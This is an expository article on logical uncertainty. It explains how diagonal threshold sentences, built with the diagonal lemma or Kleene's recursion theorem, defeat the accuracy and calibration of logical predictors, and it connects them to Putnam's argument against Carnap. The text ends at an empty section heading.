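# Diagonal sentences and the refutation of logical predictors

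## What a logical predictor is and what is asked of it

A logical predictor is a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. A diagonal sentence is equivalent to a claim about the probability that a predictor gives to that very sentence, and whoever builds it picks the claim so that the predictor's answer turns out wrong. Both belong to the study of logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that calculation alone could settle. In the 2010s researchers used diagonal sentences, and arguments close to them, against several designs for logical predictors. Some of those designs failed, and later designers had to find a way to avoid the same failure.

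### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

A computer can quickly find out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but someone who has not yet run the calculation can only guess, and the natural guess is a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the 10^100th digit, which no computer has come near, and again expects a probability of about 1/10 for each possible digit.

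Probability theory, taken strictly, does not allow a probability of 1/10 for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this example to show why. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". It must therefore be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the negation probability 1 and the claim probability 0. The only way to learn which probability is right is to compute the digit.

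Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, meaning that whoever obeys the theory must already know every consequence of what they know. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists ordinary behaviour that fits badly with it. People miscount their change and make stupid moves at chess. Someone may also be more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller, which is reasonable for a person who hasn't looked, since six digits are greater than 3 and only three are smaller. The complaint goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) discusses a version in which a person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires that person to compute the digit first, even if the computing costs more than the bet could win.

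Learning from evidence has the same problem. Bayes' theorem needs the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, written P(e|h), and, as LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out, nobody can supply that number without knowing what h implies. Let h be "this machine prints the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi" and let e be "the machine printed *odd*". Then P(e|h) is either 0 or 1, but a person who has not computed the digit cannot tell which. If the machine instead printed the result of a fair coin toss, P(e|h) would be 1/2 and the theory would work, because the result of a coin toss, unlike the digit, cannot be worked out by thinking.

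One repair, similar to one Hacking proposed, is to enforce the law about implications only once someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probability a sentence should have *before* the proof is found, which was the original question.

### Theories, proofs and programs

To state the question precisely, we need a fixed set of sentences and a fixed standard of proof, and a formal theory provides both. It consists of a formal language, a set of axioms that a program can recognise, and rules for deriving one sentence from others. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof, and a refutation of a sentence is a proof of its negation.

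The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the natural numbers. PA has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which proves 1 + 1 = 2. PA also refutes 1 + 1 = 3. A program can check line by line whether a text is a proof, so a program can also run forever, going through all possible texts in order and printing every theorem of PA.

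A sentence is decidable in PA if PA proves or refutes it, and undecidable otherwise. "1 + 1 = 3" is decidable. "PA is consistent", written as a statement about numbers, is undecidable if the theorems of PA are true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that undecidable sentences exist, and adding axioms does not get rid of them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that no computable extension of a sufficiently rich theory decides every sentence.

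A function is computable if some program, on every input n, eventually halts and outputs the right value. The function that takes n to the nth digit of pi is computable, but the function that takes a program to 1 if it ever halts and to 0 if it runs forever is not. PA can describe every computable function f, meaning that there is a formula F(x, y) such that f(n) = y exactly when PA proves that y is the only number satisfying F(n, y).

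Every true statement about the output of a halting computation is therefore a theorem, because the record of the run can serve as the basis of a proof. So the sentence about the 87,653rd digit is decidable, even if nobody knows the digit today. A short sentence about a computation can also be infeasible to check. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. It grows so fast that no computer could reach the digit even for n = 5. Since a logical predictor is itself a program, the sentences of PA include sentences about its own outputs.

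Sentences also differ in what checking finitely many cases can settle. A Π₁ (Pi-1) sentence has the form "for all n, P(n)", where a program can check P(n) for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture is one: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A single counterexample would refute it, but checking any finite number of cases cannot prove it. The conjecture was still open in September 2026. That month, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an AI model proved a weaker variant in which the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors each.

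A Π₂ (Pi-2) sentence has the form "for all m there is an n", again with a checkable condition on m and n. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every m there is a prime n larger than m such that n + 2 is also prime. A finite search cannot even refute such a sentence, because if it finds no twin primes beyond some m, the next pair may lie further out. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million separates infinitely many pairs of primes. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that the bound, 246 for twelve years, had come down to 186 by September 2026, but the conjecture itself, which requires a gap of 2, was still unproved. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much Zhang's result should raise confidence in the conjecture, and probability theory alone does not determine the answer.

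Their other example of a well-supported conjecture without a proof, the Riemann hypothesis, no longer fits that description. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, published a proof on 20 November 2026, and that two independent groups confirmed it within a day.

### The predictor and the promises

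A logical predictor takes a stage number n and a sentence φ and outputs a probability Pₙ(φ). The stage number stands for time spent thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with one row for each sentence and one column for each day. A reasoner fills in column n on day n.

The waiting predictor is a very crude program that, at stage n, searches all texts of at most n characters for a proof or refutation of φ in PA. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof, 0 if it finds a refutation, and 1/2 otherwise. It is eventually right about every decidable sentence, but it is nearly useless because it gives no information about a sentence until it has found a proof or refutation. To explain what is wrong with it, we have to say what a predictor should do.

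The classic demand is coherence, which goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964. In the formulation of Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, an assignment P of probabilities is coherent with PA if it meets two conditions:

- if PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, because the two exclude each other and PA proves that one of them holds. Coherence leaves some freedom on undecidable sentences. For example, P may give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9 as long as the negation gets 0.1. But coherence fixes the probability of every decidable sentence. Since true statements about computations are theorems, a coherent P has to give probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of pi, which is again logical omniscience. A coherent assignment describes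 what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever, and no program can compute one.

Designers therefore ask for coherence only in the limit. A predictor is a computable approximation of P if, for every sentence φ, the numbers Pₙ(φ) converge to P(φ) as n grows. The rate of convergence need not be known, so an observer may never be able to tell that the number for φ has settled. Some predictors converge to a coherent assignment in this way, for example the algorithm for the Demski prior, a 2012 proposal that builds a complete theory from randomly drawn sentences.

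The trouble is how little this promises about any particular stage. Let prg be a slow program that outputs a single number on input 7. A predictor could give probability 1 to "prg(7) = 0" and also to "prg(7) = 1" for a million stages, then finally run prg, correct both numbers, and still converge to a coherent assignment. (Uniform coherence, which Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2015, is an attempt to close this gap by constraining the predictor while it is still running.)

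Calibration is a different kind of demand because it concerns a track record. A predictor is calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true. If it gives 1/10 to each sentence of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7", about one in ten of those sentences should be true. Calibration alone is not worth much because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner can cheat, for instance by giving 80% to sentences it is sure of to repair a poor record among its other 80% predictions.

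A predictor can assign sensible probabilities and still look badly calibrated. The paper's example is a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on the parity of a digit of pi too far out to compute, so a probability of 1/2 for each is sensible. But if the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, which is 90%. If the fifth block is then false, the share of truths drops to 10% or less. The paper's calibration theorem therefore guarantees that probabilities match the long-run share of truths only where that share converges.

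Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen desirable properties from the literature, including coherence and calibration, and no predictor can have them all. In particular, no computable predictor can be both coherent in the limit and guaranteed to approach probability 1 on a "for all n" sentence as it runs through all the confirming cases. Their logical inductor treats probabilities as market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit, but it gives up the guarantee about "for all n" sentences.

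### What a refutation consists of

To refute a predictor, we state a requirement it is supposed to meet and find sentences on which it fails. The waiting predictor is an easy first example. Suppose we require that, at every stage, the probabilities of sentences that exclude each other add up to at most 1. The ten claims that the 87,653rd digit of pi is 0, 1, and so on up to 9 exclude each other, but at an early stage the waiting predictor gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 5.

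If the promise is only coherence in the limit, those ten sentences don't refute it, because the waiting predictor eventually finds the proofs and gets all ten right. Refuting this weaker promise takes undecidable sentences. Let θ be one, and let ρ be a sentence that remains undecidable after θ is added to the axioms of PA, which exists by Gödel's theorem. Then "θ and ρ" and "θ and not ρ" are mutually exclusive, and their disjunction is equivalent to θ, so coherence requires their probabilities to sum to that of θ. But all three sentences are undecidable, so the waiting predictor gives each of them 1/2 forever. Other promises concern whole sequences, for example that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 when every φₙ is a theorem and a program can write the sentences down quickly. To refute a promise of this kind, the critic has to find infinitely many bad sentences.

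These examples exploit a weakness in one particular program. A diagonal sentence can be built against any predictor, using that predictor's code. The simplest is the threshold sentence, which states that the predictor gives it a probability below 1/2 at stage n. The diagonal lemma, a standard theorem of logic, guarantees that PA has a sentence provably equivalent to this claim about itself. If the predictor's output at stage n is 0.49, the sentence is true. If the output is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. So at stage n every predictor is on the wrong side of 1/2. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the predictor is required to do. If it only has to be right eventually, it can still run its own stage n later and correct the probability.

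A guarantee about all sentences of PA also covers those a critic constructs to refute a particular predictor. It is still fair to wonder how much failure on such sentences matters, since the digits of pi and the truth of Goldbach's conjecture do not depend on what a predictor outputs. Demski and Garrabrant compare the general predicament to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will look at the map and route the road to prove it wrong. Any map would be wrong under those conditions, so one could reasonably decline to blame the mapmaker.

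## Building a sentence about the predictor's own output

A critic who wants a threshold sentence against a particular predictor starts with the predictor's source code and a stage number n. The hard part is getting the sentence to refer to itself. It can't quote itself in full, since the quotation alone would be as long as the sentence. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* discusses a trick of Quine's that works in English. The phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", written after its own quotation, forms a complete sentence that asserts its own falsehood. This sentence quotes only half of itself, and the other half is an instruction for assembling the whole. The construction in PA uses the same trick, with numbers in place of quotations.

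### Numbering the sentences and describing the predictor

The sentences of PA are about numbers, so a sentence can refer to another sentence only through a number, called its code. In 1931, Gödel built his codes from powers of primes. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, recommends the simpler method of treating each symbol as a digit and reading the whole string as a number. Suppose the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, 2 for S, 3 for = and 4 for the variable x. Then the sentence S0 = S0 has the code 21321, and the formula x = S0 has the code 4321. The code of φ is usually written ⌜φ⌝.

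A code is a number, but a formula contains only symbols, so it can mention a number only by containing a numeral, a term that names the number. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) strictly distinguishes numbers from numerals. The plain numeral for 4321 is the symbol 0 with 4321 copies of S in front of it. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) instead uses binary numerals, whose length grows only with the number of digits, which matters when we count the symbols in a proof.

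Next we describe the predictor, whose outputs we take to be fractions. Since it is a program, PA has a formula Pred(n, x, a, b) that holds exactly when the predictor, at stage n and on the sentence with code x, outputs the fraction a/b in lowest terms. A fraction a/b is below 1/2 when a + a < b. So for a fixed n, the claim that the predictor gives the sentence with code x a probability below 1/2 becomes the following formula:

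Below(x): there are a and b such that Pred(n, x, a, b) and a + a < b.

A critic can write a sentence about the predictor's output at stage 10^100 today, without running the predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that a sentence about a function's value only has to contain the function's definition, which matters when the function is very slow to compute.

### The diagonal lemma

Below(x) is a claim about whichever sentence has the code x. We still need a sentence whose own code takes the place of x. The diagonal lemma supplies one, and it does so for any property that PA can express:

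For every formula ψ(z) with one open variable z, there is a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝).

The proof only needs to substitute into a formula the code of that same formula, with its variable still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that nothing prevents this, but that the usual coding schemes rule out a sentence containing the numeral for its own code. The code of the finished sentence therefore cannot be written into ψ, since that code would have to be larger than itself.

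Let diag(u) be the code of the sentence we get when we take the formula with code u and replace its open variable with the numeral for u. (If u is not the code of such a formula, let diag(u) be 0.) For example, 4321 is the code of x = S0, so diag(4321) is the code of the false sentence "4321 = 1". With plain numerals, that code is 4,321 twos followed by 1321. Because a program can compute diag, PA has a formula Diag(u, v) for it, and for every particular number u, PA proves that diag(u) is the only v that satisfies Diag(u, v).

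The proof takes four steps, here in the form that Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, give it.

1. Let A(u) be the formula "there is a v such that Diag(u, v) and ψ(v)".
2. Let a be the code of A(u).
3. Let G be the sentence A(a), which is "there is a v such that Diag(a, v) and ψ(v)", with the numeral for a in place of u.
4. Work out diag(a). By definition, we take the formula with code a, which is A(u), and replace u with the numeral for a. The result is A(a), and that is G. So diag(a) = ⌜G⌝.

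We can carry out the calculation in step 4 within PA, so PA proves that ⌜G⌝ is the only v that satisfies Diag(a, v). G states that some v satisfies both Diag(a, v) and ψ(v). Since ⌜G⌝ is the only candidate, PA proves that G holds if and only if ψ(⌜G⌝) holds, which completes the proof.

The argument is not circular, because we write down A first, then compute its code, and only then write down G. G and ψ(⌜G⌝) are different strings of symbols that PA proves equivalent. Like Quine's sentence, G contains a name for only a part of itself, A(u), and an instruction for completing it.

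To get the threshold sentence, we put Below in place of ψ. The lemma then gives a sentence λₙ such that

PA proves: λₙ ↔ Pₙ(λₙ) < 1/2.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, define "paradoxical sentences" this way, with any fraction p between 0 and 1 as the threshold. The construction works for every predictor that always halts and outputs a fraction, however it computes that fraction.

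### The same sentence from a program that has its own source code

A second route, which programmers may find easier to follow, replaces the self-referring sentence with a program that can obtain its own text. Such programs exist by Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938, which *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) proves in one line.

For a program t that expects an input, let fix(t, s) be the program t with the input s built in. Suppose we want a program that carries out some task on its own source code. We first write a program e that takes a text t, computes fix(t, t), and carries out the task on the result. Then we let q be fix(e, e). Running q means running e on the input e, which first computes fix(e, e). The result is the source code of q, so q carries out the task on its own source code. If the task is to print the text, q prints its own source code.

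For a threshold sentence, the program q uses its own text to write down the sentence "q outputs 1", called γ. It then runs the predictor on γ at stage n and outputs 1 if the probability is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. By the design of q, γ is true if and only if Pₙ(γ) is below 1/2, and PA can prove this equivalence from the text of q. A post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses a program of this kind to test predictors. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* accounts for the agreement between the two routes by deriving Gödel's fixed point and Kleene's theorem as special cases of one theorem about functions that operate on a domain containing their names.

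The predictor can't run q and report the result, because q itself runs the predictor on γ at stage n. If that run included a complete run of q, it would contain a copy of itself and never end. A predictor that always halts therefore has to answer without finishing the simulation. A different predictor, or the same one at a later stage, can run q to the end and get γ right.

### Why PA decides the threshold sentence

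Gödel's sentence, which states that it has no proof in PA, is undecidable in PA if PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. The same lemma produces threshold sentences, but PA can prove or refute each of them because each is about a single computation that halts.

If the predictor outputs 0.49 on λₙ at stage n, the record of the run gives a PA proof that Pₙ(λₙ) = 0.49. Since PA also proves that 0.49 is below 1/2, it proves the right-hand side of the equivalence, and hence λₙ. If the output is 0.73 instead, PA proves that 0.73 is the only output, so it refutes the right-hand side, and hence λₙ. PA decides λₙ in either case, and running the predictor to stage n shows which way. A threshold sentence can therefore be a counterexample to guarantees that cover only provable or refutable sentences.

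### A worked example

Take the waiting predictor, which answers 1/2 at stage n unless it finds a proof or a refutation of at most n symbols. Let n be one million, let λ be the threshold sentence for that stage, and assume PA is sound. The predictor has three possible outputs.

Suppose the predictor returns 1. Then it has found a proof of λ, so λ is true. But λ is equivalent to the claim that the output is below 1/2, and 1 is not below 1/2, so λ is false. This is a contradiction.

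Suppose the predictor returns 0. Then it has found a refutation of λ, so λ is false. But 0 is below 1/2, so λ is true, which is again a contradiction.

So the predictor returns 1/2. Since 1/2 is not below 1/2, λ is false. PA can refute λ, as it can refute every false threshold sentence, but the refutation must have more than a million symbols, because otherwise the predictor would have found it and returned 0.

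We only need PA to be consistent, not sound. If the predictor returned 1, PA would prove λ by the proof just found and refute λ by the record of the run. If it returned 0, PA would also both prove and refute λ.

Replacing "below 1/2" with "at most 1/2" gives a sentence μ that PA proves equivalent to Pₙ(μ) ≤ 1/2. If the predictor returned 1, μ would again have a proof but be false. If it returned 0, μ would have a refutation but be true. Neither can happen, so the predictor again returns 1/2. This makes μ true, since 1/2 is at most 1/2, and its shortest proof has more than a million symbols. The predictor gives both sentences the same answer for the same reason, although the first is false and μ is true.

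The second version has a longer history in logic. The waiting predictor returns more than 1/2 only if it finds a proof, so μ amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". Luo and Xu state the reasoning as a lemma about any procedure that accepts a statement, rejects it or leaves it undecided, and is always correct when it accepts or rejects. If a statement is true exactly when the procedure does not accept it, then the procedure must leave it undecided, and the statement is true. Taking the procedure to be a search for proofs of at most n symbols gives μ, and taking it to be provability in PA with no limit on length gives Gödel's sentence, which PA never decides.

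A crude proof of μ checks, one by one, that no text of at most n symbols proves μ. If the alphabet has k symbols, there are more than kⁿ such texts, so the length of this proof is at least exponential in n. A much shorter proof starts from the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction of length n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* sketches how to derive a sentence like μ from that claim in a few steps. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports Pudlák's result that PA can prove the claim itself with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in n, meaning at most a constant times a fixed power of n. The waiting predictor therefore gives μ probability 1 at a stage later than n, but only polynomially later.

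That is still a long wait if n is 10^100, a number that takes only a few symbols to write. Yet a short argument shows that μ has a proof. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* traces this argument to the logician Rohit Parikh. If μ had no proof, it would be true, and checking all the short texts would prove it, so μ must have a proof. The waiting predictor does not use such arguments because it accepts only a proof of μ itself.

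### What each choice does

The choice between a strict and a weak inequality matters only when the predictor's output is exactly the threshold, which is the only case that can occur in the worked example. A critic attacking a promise about theorems will choose "at most" against the waiting predictor, since this gives a theorem to which the predictor assigns 1/2. For attacking a promise about refutable sentences, "below" is the right choice.

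The threshold p determines the predictor's smallest possible error. If the output is below p, the sentence is true and the output falls short of 1 by more than 1 − p. If the output is p or more, the sentence is false and the output exceeds 0 by at least p. The error is therefore at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, and this minimum is largest at p = 1/2. With p = 0.99, a predictor that answers 0.98 is nearly right. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a threshold of 1, so its sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is *not* 1. This threshold would work poorly against a program, since an output of 0.999 would make the sentence true and leave an error of only 0.001. The size of the error doesn't matter in the paper, which uses the sentence to show that a few weak axioms for probability become inconsistent when one adds the principle that whatever has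 probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1.

The sentence has to specify which stage of the predictor it refers to. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a brain scanner and asks how likely you find the claim that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10am tomorrow. Without the time, it would be unclear which of your changing opinions the scanner should check. The critic may also choose a stage later than the one at which the predictor answers. Let χ be equivalent to the claim that your later probability for χ will be below p. If you now learn that this probability will be above p, you should conclude that χ is false. This refutes the seemingly harmless principle that anyone who learns that their later probability for a sentence will exceed p should already give it at least p. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a version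 in which the present reasoner sees the later probability only with limited precision.

One threshold sentence is enough to refute a promise about every stage, but to refute a promise about the long run, the critic needs a sequence λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, … and compares each λₙ with the predictor's output at stage n. A program can generate the sequence by taking each n, writing its numeral into Below, and carrying out the four steps of the proof. Moschovakis states Kleene's theorem with extra parameters, which similarly lets a program construct a self-quoting program for each parameter value. With binary numerals, the program that generates the sentences is also fast, which matters because some promises only cover sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly.

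Finally, the predictor may toss coins. Then "the output at stage n" no longer refers to a single number, and the critic has to decide what the sentence is about. The series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives two versions, both for a predictor that guesses bits. In the first, a program runs the predictor on the program's own source code and outputs the opposite bit. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 with probability r. The program runs it with fresh coin tosses, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. The predictor's guess matches the program's output with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 when r = 1/2. The predictor can do no better than guess, but the program's output is also random, so there is no fixed correct answer for the predictor to miss.

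In the second version, the program computes the probability r and outputs 1 if and only if r is below 1/2. If the predictor tosses at most k coins, the program can go through all 2ᵏ sequences of tosses and count, so r is a definite fraction and PA decides the sentence. The post introduces this deterministic version so that the bits can stand for the truth values of logical sentences.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows how the random answers can avoid a contradiction when nobody can compute r in this way. Its oracle answers questions such as "is the probability that this machine returns 1 greater than 1/2?", and one machine asks this question about itself and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle may answer with a fair coin flip when the probability is exactly 1/2, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

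### Mistakes that void a construction

A construction fails if the predictor may run forever. Oberhoff points out an ambiguity in statements about such programs. "The program outputs something other than 1" and "the program does not output 1" are equivalent if the program halts, but if it runs forever, the first is false and the second is true. Without its limit of n symbols, the waiting predictor searches until it finds a proof or a refutation. Let λ be equivalent to "the predictor halts on λ with an output below 1/2". If the predictor halted with 1 or 0, PA would both prove and refute λ, as before. So if PA is consistent, the search never ends. Then λ is false, because there is no output, but PA can't refute it, since the search would find the refutation. The program never gives λ a probability, so the example shows that it is not a logical predictor, rather than that it gave λ the wrong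 probability.

Outputs that are real numbers cause a different problem. A program can't print infinitely many digits, so it has to give a real number through approximations. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, define such a number by a program whose kth output is a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of it. If the number is below 1/2, some approximation will be far enough below 1/2 to prove it. But if the number is exactly 1/2, no approximation can show whether it is below 1/2, and saying that it equals 1/2 requires a claim about every k. There is no general method for deciding such claims, and PA may be unable to settle the sentence. The critic can avoid this problem by writing the sentence about a single approximation, such as the one within 1/1,024. The comparison then involves only fractions, and the threshold shifts by at most 1/1,024. Logical inductors don't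 have this problem because their market prices are fractions by definition.

The construction needs a formula to substitute for ψ, so it does not apply to probability assignments for which PA has no formula. Mercier and colleagues discuss one such kind, proposed by Gaifman and Snir in 1982, that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula for such an assignment would define arithmetical truth inside arithmetic, which Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out.

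The easiest mistake is to treat a sentence about the limit like a threshold sentence. The lemma also supplies a sentence λ∞ equivalent to the claim that the predictor's probabilities for λ∞ converge to a limit below 1/2. But this claim has the form "there are a fraction r below 1/2 and a stage N such that, for every later stage m, the probability at stage m is at most r", and no finite run of the predictor settles it.

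If PA is sound and the probabilities converge to 1 on every theorem and to 0 on every refutable sentence, PA can't decide λ∞. If PA proved λ∞, the limit would be 1 and λ∞ would be false. If PA refuted it, the limit would be 0 and λ∞ would be true. Either way, PA would prove a false sentence. So a predictor may converge to 0.6 on λ∞, which makes λ∞ false, and still be coherent in the limit, because coherence fixes only the probabilities of decidable sentences. The waiting predictor answers 1/2 on λ∞ at every stage.

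## Choosing the promise to break: accuracy and calibration

A threshold sentence puts the predictor on the wrong side of 1/2 at one stage, but this refutes the predictor only if it was supposed to have a property that such an error rules out. The predictor can still be coherent in the limit, because it can correct itself later, but it fails to be accurate, meaning that its probabilities lie close to the truth, or calibrated. Both standards apply to any forecaster, including people who predict the weather, and philosophers and statisticians worked out the arguments against guaranteeing either one decades before anyone designed a logical inductor.

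### What each threshold sentence costs

We measure accuracy with a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the truth. If a predictor gives a sentence the probability q, its squared error is (1 − q)² when the sentence is true and q² when it is false. Its log loss, in bits, is −log₂ q when the sentence is true and −log₂(1 − q) when it is false. A predictor that is certain and wrong has a squared error of 1 and an infinite log loss. A predictor that answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 and a log loss of one bit, whether the sentence is true or false.

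Now take the threshold sentence λ for the stage at which the predictor answers. λ is true if the predictor's answer q is below 1/2 and false otherwise, so each possible answer has a definite error.

| Output on λ | λ is | Squared error | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | true | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 0.4 | true | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| 0.49 | true | 0.2601 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | false | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | false | 0.36 | 1.32 |
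| 0.9 | false | 0.81 | 3.32 |

If q is below 1/2, the squared error is (1 − q)², which is more than 1/4, and the log loss is more than one bit. If q is 1/2 or more, the squared error is q², which is at least 1/4, and the log loss is at least one bit. Both losses are smallest at q = 1/2, where they equal those of an uninformed guess. On N threshold sentences, one for each of N stages, every deterministic predictor therefore has a total squared error of at least N/4 and a total log loss of at least N bits. A program that always prints 1/2 achieves both minimums, and a predictor that gives any other answer to any of the sentences does worse.

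Forecasters of a fair coin also have an average loss of one bit per toss, but nobody can do better. With threshold sentences, a second program can run the predictor first and then get every sentence right, for a total loss of zero.

A log loss of N bits or more means that the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the N correct answers is at most 2⁻ᴺ. After 20 threshold sentences, the predictor has therefore given the correct answers, taken together, a probability of less than one in a million.

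### Why the same sentences ruin calibration

A predictor with a large loss might still be calibrated. For example, a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to heads on every toss of a fair coin has a loss of one bit per toss but is perfectly calibrated. Calibration therefore requires a separate check.

Suppose a predictor answers 200 threshold sentences, giving 0.4 to the first 100 and 0.5 to the other 100. The first 100 are all true, because 0.4 is below 1/2, and the other 100 are all false. Calibration would require about 40 true sentences in the first group and 50 in the second, but the actual numbers are 100 and 0.

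A check that pools all the sentences would miss most of this failure. The predictor's average probability is 0.45 and half the sentences are true, so it looks close to calibrated. If it instead alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the average probability and the share of true sentences would both be exactly 1/2. The failure shows only when we group the sentences by the probability they received.

No other choice of answers would have been calibrated. In any group of threshold sentences that receive the same probability q, all are true if q is below 1/2, and all are false otherwise. Calibration would require q to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which contradicts the condition on q in each case.

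We can use the record to repair the program so that it prints 1 wherever it used to print 0.4 and 0 wherever it used to print 0.5. The repaired program is perfect on these 200 sentences, but it is a new predictor with its own source code, so a critic can write 200 new sentences about it.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a function that gives the probability of any hypothesis given any evidence. Putnam regarded such a function as the design of a learning machine and asked whether there could be a best one.

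Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument for the simplest possible world. Individuals x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on turn up in a fixed order, and each either has a property G or lacks it. A computable hypothesis h is a program that states for every individual whether it has G. Putnam set two conditions on the probability function P, here with the second in the simpler form that later writers use:

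- if h is true, then after enough confirming cases P gives the next case that h predicts a probability above 0.5, and keeps doing so from then on;
- P is computable.

Putnam imposed the first condition because he thought scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a function meant to reconstruct their reasoning must detect it too. The second condition makes P a method that somebody could follow. To show that no P meets both conditions, we can take any computable P and build a hypothesis h as follows.

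1. Compute the probability that x₀ has G. If it is above 0.5, let h state that x₀ lacks G. Otherwise let h state that x₀ has G.
2. Treat that statement as observed, and compute the probability that x₁ has G, given what h states about x₀. Again let h state that x₁ lacks G if the probability is above 0.5, and that it has G otherwise.
3. Continue in the same way with each later individual, given everything h states about the earlier ones.

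Since P is computable, a program can carry out these steps, so h is a computable hypothesis. If h is true, P never gives the next case a probability above 0.5, however many cases have confirmed h, so the first condition fails.

The hypothesis h that defeats a predictor can be a simple pattern that doesn't look designed to defeat it. For Laplace's rule of succession, which belongs to a family of rules that Carnap studied, h is plain alternation. The rule gives the next individual a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of having G when s of the first n had it. At the start this is 1/2, so under h, x₀ has G. The probability is then 2/3, so x₁ lacks G. Next it is 2/4, so x₂ has G, and then 3/5, so x₃ lacks G. Because the rule counts how many individuals had G and ignores their order, even after a million alternating cases it gives the correct next outcome a probability of no more than 1/2.

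Putnam's original second condition was weaker than requiring P itself to be computable. It required only that one can compute how many further confirming cases will push the probability of the next case above 0.5. This is enough for a critic to construct a computable pattern in which every individual has G until the probability of another G exceeds 0.5, the next one lacks G, and the cycle repeats forever. At every break, P gives G a probability above 0.5 and the individual lacks G.

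Sterkenburg reports two answers from Carnap. The first was that Carnap's published methods do not assume that the individuals come in any order, so Putnam's difficulty does not arise for them. This is a weak defence, since Carnap agreed elsewhere that order can matter and planned to deal with it. The second was that only "laws of finite span" deserve attention, that is, laws in which each case depends only on a fixed number of cases just before it. Putnam's own example was the hypothesis that the individuals at prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing scientific methods could establish it, but Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously.

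Carnap's second answer does work. A program can list all the deterministic laws of finite span, and a computable function can mix them so as to learn every one. The diagonal hypothesis against that function is then not a law of finite span. But Carnap has to give up the claim that the function can learn whatever science can learn.

Putnam also thought that only probability functions had this problem. In ordinary science, people propose hypotheses and keep the first one that fits the data. He thought this practice met both conditions, because it settles on any true computable hypothesis *if somebody ever proposes it*. Sterkenburg disagrees, and the argument fails because of the italicised clause. If a program generates the proposals, the whole procedure is itself a computable predictor, and the construction yields a true hypothesis that the program never proposes. If people supply the proposals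 from outside, a Bayesian can accept them too.

### What became of the universal prior

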